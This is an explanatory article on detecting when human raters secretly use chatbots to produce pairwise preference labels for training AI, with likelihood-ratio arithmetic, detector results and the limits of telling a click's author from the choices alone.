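# Detecting model assistance in pairwise preference labels, and why it is harder than in free text

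## Preference labels and the ways raters use models to produce them

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a person, known as a rater, chose as better. Companies buy these labels in bulk and train chatbots on them. Buyers often forbid raters to use a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) for the work, but a rater can paste both responses into a chatbot and click whichever one it picks. This is harder to detect than model use in an essay or a written review, where the phrasing may be a clue, because the label contains only the choice. Anyone checking a pool of raters therefore has to work out what can be inferred from the choices alone about who made them.

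Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contains a pair that shows what the work is like. A user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. Response A bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practice their slides, sleep, and stop overthinking it. Response B says that the panic is normal and suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing one or two points to get across. The rater reads both and clicks "B is better". Many people would do the same, though someone who dislikes being soothed could pick A in good faith.

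Some buyers ask raters how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public NVIDIA dataset whose raters used a six-point scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no option for a tie, but raters could reject both responses. They also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. Other jobs require more writing. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors on an OpenAI project read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. A checker can examine such text where it exists, but raters can take the choice from a model and still write the reason themselves.

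### From a click to a chatbot

A label has four parts in the notation of Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*: a prompt, two responses, and a choice that takes the value 0 or 1. A developer gathers many of these and fits a reward model, which is usually a language model altered so that it gives any response a single number for quality. The standard link between those numbers and the clicks is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A scores a and response B scores b, then

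probability that a person picks B = exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If the reward model scores the blunt reply 1 and the warm reply 2, the formula predicts that a person will pick the warm one about 73% of the time. Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the formula.

Next, the chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot toward replies that score well. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimization. With either method, a single label has little effect, but the chatbot picks up preferences that run through thousands of labels. If raters tend to prefer warm replies, the chatbot becomes warmer. If a third of the raters copy their choices from one commercial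 chatbot, the new chatbot also picks up some of that chatbot's preferences.

### Why pay for a person's choice

Lambert reports that in academic work model-generated preference data performs comparably to human data, and it costs far less. Leading laboratories nevertheless treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Some evidence suggests that human filtering improves preference data more than filtering by language models alone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of filtering a pool of unverified preference pairs before training a reward model on it. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. But the language models date from 2025 or earlier, and the human raters could consult search engines and chatbots, so the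 gap is weak evidence of how today's models would do.

Even if the model's choice is just as good, the buyer has paid for a human's judgment and could have run the model directly. Human labels in the Skywork project cost between $0.10 and $0.70 per pair, and Lambert's example of a smaller data contract costs about $500,000.

Model use can also make raters' labels less independent. Liu and colleagues stress that preference work typically has no "true label", since two careful people may want different things from a reply, so buyers often collect several opinions per pair. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA required three to five raters on each pair, kept the three answers closest to one another and dropped the rest as outliers. If three of five raters paste the pair into the same chatbot, their answers will tend to match. If the other two raters disagree, the filter drops the answers of the only people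 who read the responses, and the chatbot's opinion, counted three times, looks like consensus.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as a source of labels. It favors its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. Its accuracy as a judge (86.0% on RewardBench, then a common test) limits the quality of the data. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict a company's commercial use of the data. The accuracy figure is old now, but the other two concerns don't depend on it. A buyer can allow for these problems only if they know that a model made the labels.

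Preference labels can also pass a judge model's traits to the model trained on them. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model wrote lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal such as cats, served as the judge. For each prompt, the researchers compared how probable each list was under the cat-loving instruction and under a neutral one. They labeled the list whose probability rose most "preferred" and the list whose probability rose least or fell most "dispreferred". After training on these labels, the first model leaned more toward cats when asked for its favorite animal, even though the lists never mentioned animals. The effect was weaker for pandas, and results across animals were uneven.

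It is doubtful how far this applies to a rater with a chatbot open in another tab. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that subtracting the neutral judge removes whatever all judges have in common, which in their design was at least 96% of a judge's effect. Real labels contain all of that shared part. When Kim and Choi left it in and trained on the judge's full numerical scores, they still established transfer in 17 of 48 set-ups, but they detected none when the judge came from a different model family than the student. Buyers therefore have reason to want to know which model produced the labels, but no one has yet measured the harm from ordinary raters who cheat.

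Sellers of human labels explicitly promise human judgment. Mercor, which supplies contractors for OpenAI's models, says that it hires experts for their "expertise and judgement" and that its contracts prohibit the use of language models (Cox, 2026). *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, the article that reports these statements, is about contractors who lost their jobs for breaking such rules.

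### Four kinds of model assistance

Raters use models in several quite different ways, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A rater has 100 pairs to judge. In 80 of them the better response is fairly clear, and the rater's own choice would match a chatbot's on 72. The other 20 are hard, and the two would match on only 10, which is what chance would produce. Working alone, this rater would therefore agree with the chatbot on 82 of the 100 pairs.

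In full substitution, the rater submits the chatbot's choice every time. The rater's labels then match the chatbot's on all 100 pairs, but only 18 differ from what the rater would have chosen alone, because the two would have agreed on the other 82.

A rater may instead use the chatbot only on hard items. Agreement rises to 92, and 10 labels change, all of them among the 20 hard pairs. Handing over a fifth of the work therefore causes more than half of the changes that full substitution would cause. The hard pairs are also where a buyer is most likely to be paying for expertise.

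Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) give a formal version of these two habits in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. In their model, each rater has a judgment that takes effort and a "cheap signal", such as a chatbot's answer, that takes none. Under a strategy they call naive, the rater reports the effortful judgment with some probability p and otherwise reports something that does not depend on it. Full substitution is the case where p is zero and the rater always reports the chatbot's answer. Hard-item use fits less neatly, because the strategy chooses between the two at random, while a real rater turns to the chatbot for pairs that look like work.

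The model's influence is harder to determine when a rater asks it and then decides. The rater reads the responses, sees the chatbot's choice, and makes what they believe is their own decision. Experiments on a related task suggest that the advice influences that decision. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with an AI assistant. When the assistant showed its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning, raters did worse than unaided raters on the items where the assistant was wrong. Preference questions mostly have no right answer, so the same influence would probably appear in preference labels as a shift toward the model's preferences. In the invented example, a rater who gives way on half of the 18 disagreements changes 9 labels and ends up agreeing with the chatbot on 91 pairs. The rater who used the chatbot only on hard items agrees with it on 92. These totals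 are too close to tell the two raters apart, although the first read every pair and the second skipped a fifth of them.

Finally, a rater may use a model only to translate or to check facts. The rater still makes the choice, but learning from the model that the code in response A does not run, for example, can change the label. A fluent translation can also hide clumsy phrasing that the rater was supposed to mark down. The Skywork project allowed raters to use models this way and required it for some code, but its protocol banned full reliance on a model and required raters to make the final judgment themselves. Liu and colleagues found that when raters without language-model tools relabeled pairs from the project's verified set, they matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement between people, but the figures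 don't show how much.

Buyers' rules on this last habit vary a lot, and some forbid what others ask raters to do. HelpSteer3's raters could search the web but not use language-model tools. The OpenAI contractors who review other contractors' work may not even use AI translation or the writing aid Grammarly, according to the internal document that Cox quotes.

Researchers who run online behavioral studies face the same problem but classify it differently. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) distinguish partial mediation, which includes translation, help with wording and advice on answers, from full delegation, where an AI agent completes the whole study. They describe the two as ends of a continuum with no clear cutoffs. For preference labels, it makes more sense to divide partial mediation by whether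 the rater saw the model's judgment of the pair, because advice on which response is better can bring the model's preferences into the label, while translation mostly can't.

### Terms, and the two errors a checker can make

An honest rater makes the choices without a model. Raters who use a model only to translate or look something up still count as honest, even if their contract forbids it; whether to enforce that clause is a separate decision. A model user submits a model's choices as their own on some or all pairs. Raters who ask a model for its choice and then decide fall in between, and count as model users on the pairs where they simply accept its choice.

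A model judge is a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. The reference judge is a model judge that the checker runs on the same pairs the raters saw, and the agreement rate is the share of pairs on which a rater and the reference judge choose the same response. The checker rarely knows which chatbot a model user consulted, or with what prompt, so a full substituter's agreement rate will usually be below the 100% in the example above. Honest raters also agree with the reference judge on many pairs because one response is plainly better.

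Any test that flags raters can flag an honest one, who may then lose pay or a job, or miss a rater who used a model, whose labels then stay in the training data. The false flag rate is the share of honest raters whom the test flags.

In a hypothetical group of seven raters whose habits the checker knows, three use a model and have agreement rates of 95%, 90% and 80%. The other four are honest, with rates of 86%, 82%, 76% and 71%. A threshold of 88% flags no honest raters but misses the model user at 80%. Lowering it to 79% catches all three model users but also flags two of the four honest raters, a false flag rate of 50%. No threshold classifies all seven correctly, because two honest raters have higher agreement rates than the lowest model user.

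AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a test ranks raters before anyone sets a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen model user ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest rater. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Three model users and four honest raters make 12 pairs. The model users at 95% and 90% each rank above all four honest raters, and the one at 80% ranks above only the honest raters at 76% and 71%. The model user therefore ranks higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.83.

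A detector with a respectable AUC can still wrongly flag many raters, because AUC does not account for how rare model users are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters use a model, and the chosen threshold catches 40 of them with a false positive rate of 10%. The test then flags 135 people, 95 of whom did not use a model.

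## Why a choice carries less evidence of its author than a written answer

Some people can recognize machine-written prose with very few mistakes. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 English nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words each. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic, and language models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The readers had no training and weren't told which answers they had got wrong. Five of them often used language models for writing or editing. By majority vote, those five identified 149 of the 150 machine-written articles and flagged none of the human ones.

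Experience with the models made the difference. Four other readers, who rarely or never used models for writing, judged the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the machine-written ones but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They were nearly as confident as the experts. The experts had weaknesses too. One took slang and contractions as signs of a human author and caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that used both freely. The vote worked so well partly because the five readers noticed different things.

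Readers wrote a paragraph explaining each decision. Vocabulary came up in 53% of the explanations (models of that period overused words like "crucial" and "testament"), sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. Readers also noticed quotations in which every expert spoke the same way, and a lack of surprise or humor. One reader watched for names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

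General-purpose models can now also do this job. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave recent models a single document and a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

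### What reviewers look for

The companies that supply OpenAI's contractors rely on human reviewers to catch model use. According to Cox, who reported on them in September 2026, reviewers watch for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes), and work finished very quickly. An internal document bans GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, and all similar tools as unreliable. It also instructs reviewers to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue," and forbids them to tell contractors what raised their suspicion.

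Two of the contractors Cox interviewed said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts don't show how often reviewers accuse honest contractors.

The results for Gemini 4 Carbon make the ban on detectors seem dated, but the documents in that test averaged 751 words. A contractor would probably write far less about a chatbot's reply, and short texts are much harder to classify.

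Academic researchers use similar clues. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from online workers. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using models, 64% cited an AI-like style and 64% cited unusually fast work. Generic fluency came next at 43%, followed by similar answers from different workers and leftover formatting marks, both at 32%.

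A bare click has no vocabulary, punctuation or formatting. Response times are still available and can help in some circumstances. Reviewers can also still compare workers, but similarity is much weaker evidence. If two people submit the same paragraph, at least one of them almost certainly copied it, whereas two people who both click B may simply both prefer B, and even two people tossing coins would match half the time. For a reviewer who has only clicks, the "overall pattern" is mostly a record of which responses the rater chose.

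### The most that one label can add

The standard measure of a clue's strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if the rater is a model user than if the rater is honest. A ratio of 1 means the observation is useless. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a test based on this ratio is the best possible detector when the checker knows how both kinds of author behave. They wrote about text, but this general statistical result also holds for clicks.

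In the previous section's example, a user panics about a presentation and gets one blunt reply and one warm reply. If 80% of honest raters would choose the warm reply, that choice is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable from a rater who uses a model as from an honest rater. The ratio reaches 1.25 only if every rater who uses a model would choose the warm reply.

The same reasoning works for any pair. Let h be the share of honest raters who would choose the option. The likelihood ratio is the corresponding share of model users divided by h, and since no share can exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/h. It is convenient to take natural logarithms, because ratios from independent labels multiply while their logarithms add:

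evidence from one choice = ln(share of model users who make it / h) ≤ ln(1/h)

Evidence is positive when it points to a model user and negative when it points to an honest rater. A choice that 80% of honest raters would make can add at most 0.22 to the total. The limit rises to 0.69 if 50% would make it, and to 1.61 if 20% would.

A cautious checker might want a total likelihood ratio of 1,000 before acting, which is evidence of 6.9. The threshold needs to be high because most raters are probably honest. If 5% of a pool are model users, the odds that a given rater is one start at 1 to 19, and a ratio of 1,000 raises them to about 53 to 1. At the limits just given, reaching 6.9 takes at least 31 labels if 80% of honest raters would make each choice, 10 labels if half would, and 5 labels if a fifth would.

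Those are best cases, because in them every model user makes the choice in question. If 80% of model users choose the warm reply and 80% of honest raters do too, that choice gives no evidence about whether a rater used a model. A checker learns only from pairs on which people and models tend to choose differently.

The previous section's invented example shows how unevenly the evidence can be spread across pairs. The rater's own choices would match a chatbot's on 90% of the 80 clear pairs and on half of the 20 hard ones. Suppose other honest raters are similar and the checker has the chatbot's exact answers. If a rater copies the chatbot throughout, each clear pair adds 0.11 to the evidence and each hard pair adds 0.69. The 20 hard pairs then supply about 62% of the total, though they are only a fifth of the pairs.

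Evidence that a rater is honest has no such limit. If a model user would almost never choose the blunt reply, choosing it is strong evidence of honesty. But the checker can seldom be sure what a model user's chatbot would have chosen, so it is unwise to clear a rater because of one or two unusual choices.

### What an average label adds

A checker usually starts by measuring how often raters agree with a reference judge across many pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that raters who use a model agree with the judge on 85% of pairs and honest raters on 65%. Real rates depend on the task and the models.

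Each agreement adds ln(0.85/0.65) = 0.27 to the evidence. Each disagreement adds ln(0.15/0.35) = −0.85, so one disagreement cancels about three agreements. For a model user, the average is

0.85 × 0.27 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.10 per label

At that rate, the total reaches 6.9 after about 68 labels. An honest rater's total falls by an average of 0.12 per label.

After 68 labels, only about half of model users would have reached 6.9, because some would by chance disagree with the judge more often than usual. It would take about 150 labels for 95% of them to reach 6.9.

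The answer also depends heavily on how often honest raters agree with the judge. The numbers below assume that model users still agree with it 85% of the time.

| Agreement rate of honest raters | Average evidence per label from a model user | Labels needed to reach 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.10 | about 68 |
| 75% | 0.030 | about 232 |
| 80% | 0.008 | about 824 |

Halving the gap between the two groups more than triples the number of labels needed, and halving it again multiplies that number by three and a half. The same check therefore needs much more data as model judges come to choose more like people, or when most pairs have one clearly better response.

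This measure also fails to catch careless raters. One contractor told Cox about choosing responses at random, or deliberately picking the worst one, while working for various AI companies. A rater who picks at random agrees with the judge on about half the pairs, which produces average evidence of −0.29 per label. Someone who never reads the responses therefore looks honest more than twice as fast as an honest rater. The calculation compares model users only with honest raters, so a checker has to look for other kinds of bad work separately.

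### The same calculation for text

Text detection follows similar arithmetic, with tokens in place of labels. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 130 tokens make roughly 100 words of English. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses: a person wrote the text, or a model did. If the false alarm rate is fixed, the chance of missing a machine-written text shrinks exponentially as the number of tokens grows, and it shrinks faster when human and model text differ more per token on average. Their simplest version assumes that tokens are independent, which makes detection look easier than it is.

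Suppose each token in a machine-written text yields evidence of 0.05 on average. A 130-token answer then yields 6.5, while a checker would need 68 average labels to collect 6.9. A rater's first written answer could therefore reveal almost as much as a day or more of labeling.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and published results suggest it is generous. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) tested simple detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, with thresholds meant to flag 5% of human texts at every length. The best detector, Binoculars, is free and compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. It caught 11% of machine-written passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Averaged over all the machine-written passages, caught or missed, its verdict at 200 tokens provides about 1.1 units of evidence, or 0.006 per token.

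A similar estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 0.009 per token, assuming 751 words are about 1,000 tokens. At these rates, a 130-token answer carries 0.7 to 1.1, as much evidence as 7 to 11 average labels. Both estimates are probably low, because a yes-or-no verdict discards some of what the detector measured, but they are well below 0.05 per token.

Short justifications also provide little evidence. HelpSteer3's raters wrote a sentence or two with each choice, which might come to 50 tokens. Binoculars caught 22% of machine-written passages at that length, so its result provides 0.17 of evidence on average, less than two labels do. A better detector would provide more, but a buyer shouldn't expect a brief comment to settle who made the choice.

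Longer texts can carry much more evidence than a label. When Gemini 4 Carbon flags a document of typical length from its test, the flag alone is worth about 9.1, as much as 90 average labels. That figure rests on a single false alarm, so it could easily be wrong. Among 812 news articles published after the model's release that another detector classified as human-written, it flagged 0.5%. Some of those may have been machine-written, but if all of them were false alarms, a flag is worth about 5.3, or 52 labels.

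### Disguised text and plentiful labels

A rater who wants to hide model use can reword the text. Russell and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o paraphrase its own articles and, separately, by giving o1-pro a guide to the experts' clues with instructions to avoid them. The experts' majority vote was right on all 60 articles in each test. On the o1-pro articles, the automatic detectors GPTZero and Binoculars caught only 47% and 7%, while Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 90%.

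Retyping a chatbot's answer does even less to hide it from a reader, because the words are the same, but it does hide the act of pasting. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes, tab switches and copying in surveys of 250 online workers, and concluded that copying and pasting was a relatively reliable sign of model use. However, they did not know for certain who had used a model. They also counted respondents as model users only if a model had helped with at least one written answer, so someone who used a chatbot only for the multiple-choice answers would not have been counted.

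A rater who uses a model to choose a preference label usually has no text to paste back and only clicks a button. Copying the two responses into a chatbot might leave a trace in the rating software, but photographing the screen would not.

A more careful rater could take the chatbot's ideas and write them up from scratch. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as a model's in 98% of these stories and flagged none of the fully human documents in the same sample. Gemini 4 Argon identified only 30%, so this ability varies a lot even among the newest models.

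The objection is stronger when answers are short. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested detectors on answers to three real surveys. When a model wrote the answers from the questions alone, the best detectors reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.93. When a model polished a person's own answers, the range fell to 0.55 to 0.74. When it imitated one respondent throughout a survey, most scores were between 0.50 and 0.65, not much better than guessing. Measuring habits across all of a respondent's answers, such as how much their length varied, raised the average AUC for these imitations from 0.61 to 0.75.

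Text can be poor evidence when it is brief and the rater makes some effort to disguise it. Labels are even easier to disguise, because reversing a few choices takes no skill and hardly any time. Suppose the model user with an 85% agreement rate reverses one choice in ten at random. The agreement rate falls to 78%, the average evidence per label drops from 0.10 to 0.04, and a checker needs about 172 labels instead of 68.

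The other objection is that a rater may produce hundreds of labels in a week, and even weak evidence adds up. Chakraborty and colleagues make this argument for text, using the example of a Twitter account. A single post may provide little evidence of whether its author is a bot, but a checker can collect many posts from the same account. They prove that if human and machine output differ at all, a checker can tell them apart given enough independent samples.

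In principle, evidence of assistance also accumulates across labels. If assisted raters agree with the model 85% of the time and unassisted raters 65%, a single label separates the two groups with an AUC of only 0.60, but 68 labels from each rater raise it to 0.997. A buyer with a stable pool of raters and a few hundred labels from each would therefore seem able to detect assistance reliably.

That calculation assumes that a model user behaves the same way on every pair. If a rater uses a model on a random fifth of pairs, the agreement rate rises only from 65% to 69%, and the checker would need about 1,900 labels to reach 6.9, which is more than many raters will ever produce. Even with a rater who uses a model on every pair, the evidence becomes strong only after the buyer has paid for the first 68 labels and may have trained a model on them.

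The calculation also assumes that all honest raters share the same agreement rate, but some people's tastes are closer to a model's than others'. An honest rater who agrees with the judge on 85% of pairs accumulates evidence of 0.10 per label, just as a model user would. Collecting more labels from that person makes the checker more confident in a false accusation.

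## What a trained detector can learn from scores alone

The calculations so far used one fact about each label: whether it matched a reference judge's choice. A checker who also looks at the responses can learn more. Some raters prefer the longer reply on pair after pair, and some never use the ends of a rating scale. A program can learn which of these habits are typical of models. Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Who's Your Judge?*

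They call the task judgment detection. The detector receives a group of judgments and the responses being judged, but no written justifications, and classifies the whole group as human or model.

### From a pair of responses to a verdict

Li and colleagues took human judgments from four public datasets. In HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, raters gave each response five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Peer reviewers for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, gave each paper five scores, including one for their confidence. In ANTIQUE, crowd workers judged how relevant passages were to a question, and the detector uses rankings of three passages. HelpSteer3 has one score per pair of responses, showing which is better and by how much.

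The researchers then had 20 language models make the same kinds of judgment. The newest, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the best models.

J-Detector turns each judgment into a list of numbers. The list includes the scores and simple measurements of the responses, such as word count, sentence length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and how often hedges like "possibly" occur. It also includes ratings of each response's style, formatting, wording and general quality from a small language model, Qwen3-8B. For a pair, the detector also uses the differences between the two responses.

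The panicking user from the first section gets a blunt reply A and a warm reply B. Suppose B is 40 words longer, Qwen3-8B prefers its style, and a rater marks B "much better". This label is mild evidence of model assistance if the models in the training data gave strong verdicts for longer, more polished replies more often than people did.

J-Detector learns such rules with decision trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers, such as whether the verdict is "much better" or whether B is over 30 words longer, and ends in an estimate. Li and colleagues tried a random forest, which averages many trees, and two boosting methods, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. The detector then sums the evidence over the group, much as the previous section added logarithms.

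### Five scores against one

The table gives the best AUC on each dataset with four judgments per group.

| Dataset | Each judgment contains | Adapted text detectors | J-Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | five scores for one response | 0.997 | 1.00 |
| NeurIPS reviews | five scores for one paper | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ANTIQUE | a ranking of three passages | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| HelpSteer3 | one score for a pair | 0.66 | 0.77 |

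Four judgments from HelpSteer2 contain 20 scores, and a detector trained on those scores separates people from models almost perfectly. With only the four scores from four HelpSteer3 judgments, its AUC is 0.77, which isn't much use for accusing anyone. If the detector's outputs for people and for models follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false flag rate would catch about 27% of model groups. In a pool of 1,000 raters with 50 model users, it would catch about 14 of the model users and wrongly flag about 48 honest raters.

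The adapted text detectors are RoBERTa and Longformer, small language models that researchers often train to recognize machine-written text. Here their input was the scores as text. They do well when each judgment has several scores, because they can learn how the scores vary together, such as whether complexity rises with helpfulness. A single score has no such pattern, so the remaining clues are in how it relates to the responses. The detectors failed to pick up these clues even when the researchers added the responses to the input, and RoBERTa's AUC on HelpSteer3 fell from 0.645 to 0.634. J-Detector does better because its input already includes measurements of the responses' length, readability and style.

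When asked directly, the language model Qwen3-8B did no better than chance. Its AUC was about 0.50 on all four datasets, even after Li and colleagues gave it lists of habits that distinguish models from people.

Earlier work suggests why a detector can recognize a model from several scores. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) found that models' ratings had skewed distributions, and that when a model rated several qualities at once, some of its scores pulled others toward them. People do something similar when a good overall impression raises every score, so the detector has to rely on differences in degree. The score with the strongest model bias was complexity on HelpSteer2 and confidence on the NeurIPS reviews.

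Newer models still use rating scales differently from people. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, fill in a ten-question form about hateful comments on social media. A scale built from the models' answers ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. But all nine models marked comments as hateful more readily than the median person did, and they were generally stricter than expected on the questions about violence and genocide. A checker who saw only which of two comments a rater found more hateful would miss most of these differences. The experiment didn't test a detector, and hate speech is very different from chatbot replies.

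### What makes model judgments easier to detect

Li and colleagues report their other results as F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of flagged groups that really came from a model, and recall is the share of model groups that the detector flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector at the end of the first section caught 40 of 50 model users and flagged 135 people in all, which gives a precision of 30%, a recall of 80%, and an F1 of 43%. If half of the 1,000 raters had been model users, the same detector would have had an F1 of 84%. An F1 from a test with equal numbers of human and model groups is therefore a poor guide to performance in a pool where model users are rare. In a balanced test, tossing a coin gives an F1 of 50% and flagging everyone gives 67%, so scores in the 60s are poor.

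| Change | Dataset | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 16 judgments per group | HelpSteer3 | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| Reducing the graded scale to a bare direction | HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| Keeping one of five scores | NeurIPS reviews | 97.2% | 72.3% |
| Mixing judgments from several models | HelpSteer2 | 99.8% | 66.9% |

Larger groups improve detection about as much as expected if each label's evidence adds to the total. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.77 from four labels corresponds to evidence of about 0.14 per label, slightly more than the 0.10 in the previous section's example. If evidence adds in this way, a detector with 16 labels should classify about 85% of groups correctly, and a detector should need about 50 labels to reach the cautious checker's total of 6.9.

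Those labels record the strength of each preference as well as its direction. When Li and colleagues merged "slightly better", "better" and "much better" into one category, most of the signal disappeared. If an F1 of 57.7% means that the detector classified about 58% of groups correctly, each label carries only about 0.02, and a checker would need more than 300 of them. This estimate is crude, but a checker whose labels don't record strength will probably need closer to 300 than 50.

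*Who's Your Judge?* also offers a formula for how these factors combine:

detectability = 1 − exp(−β × m × d × ln S × Δ²)

Here m is the number of judgments in the group, d is the number of scores in each judgment, and S is the number of levels on the scale. Δ measures how differently people and models distribute their answers, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and β is a constant that depends on the data and the model. ln S is 1.95 for a seven-level scale and 0.69 for a bare two-level choice, so under the formula one graded label counts as much as 2.8 bare choices if everything else stays the same.

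The measured loss was larger, probably because merging the levels also shrinks Δ when people and models differ mainly in how strongly they express a preference. The formula also overstates the value of extra scores because it treats each one as a separate observation. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so raters were giving nearly the same score twice.

The drop when Li and colleagues mixed several models, up to ten at a time, suggests that J-Detector's near-perfect results came from learning the habits of particular models more than anything common to all of them. Raters in a real pool will use different chatbots. A checker could train a separate detector for each popular chatbot, but the false flags would add up. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 1% of honest raters could together flag almost 10% of them.

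Li and colleagues also found that models were harder to detect the higher they scored on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. Larger models were harder to detect than smaller ones in the same family, and commercial models were generally harder than open ones. A rater who cheats will probably use a recent commercial chatbot, which is the worst case for the detector.

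Other studies have also found that some models judge much as people do. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 23 of 54 model judges agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. Sachdeva and Boudol found that, among 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to mark comments as hateful, which brings them closer to the typical person. These results don't rule out a working detector, because a judge can agree with people on average and still have unusual scoring patterns.

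### How far these results apply to real raters

Li and colleagues produced the model judgments themselves, so they knew where every judgment came from, but their study included no real cases of cheating. Xu and Malkin make the same criticism of research on text detection, where researchers have mostly tested detectors on output they generated themselves rather than on answers from real model users. A rater who uses a chatbot on a fifth of pairs would produce a mixture of human and model labels, and the main tests don't include such mixtures.

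The human labels are also cleaner than those in a live pool. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes discarding about half of all annotations, including those from raters who often disagreed with others. HelpSteer3 had a similar filter. Honest but eccentric raters whose work NVIDIA would have dropped are the kind a checker might wrongly flag.

Some HelpSteer3 raters may have broken NVIDIA's ban on language-model tools, so some of the labels treated as human may have come from models. The effect is probably small. If a tenth of the human groups had come from chatbots, a true AUC of 0.80 would have been measured as 0.77.

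Part of the detector's success, however, could come from a difference between the rating forms. HelpSteer3's raters had no option for a tie, so a 0 appears in NVIDIA's overall scores only as the rounded average of several raters' answers. Li and colleagues' prompt let the models choose 0 directly. This difference wouldn't exist in a pool where everyone had the same options.

Evasion is a bigger problem. A rater who asks a chatbot "which is better?" may get only "B" in reply, and then has to choose the strength of the preference alone. J-Detector's results on HelpSteer3 depend heavily on strength, so this rater would be much harder to catch, even without trying to hide. A rater who did try could shift a few strengths by one step or tell the chatbot to answer like a hurried crowd worker, but Li and colleagues tested neither tactic.

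The detector also needs examples of both human and model labels. Each of its training sets had more than 60,000 entries. In a separate test on peer reviews, meant to imitate a new conference with little data, Li and colleagues trained it on 60 examples. It scored 64.4%, compared with 67.2% for a text detector and 74.6% for the two combined. A buyer can generate model labels cheaply, but may need trusted staff or a supervised room to collect labels that are certainly human.

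Those trusted people also have to resemble the raters being checked. In HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly chose "better", while raters from another, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, though the prompts differed too. A detector trained only on Scale AI's raters could easily mistake Translated's more cautious ratings for a model's.

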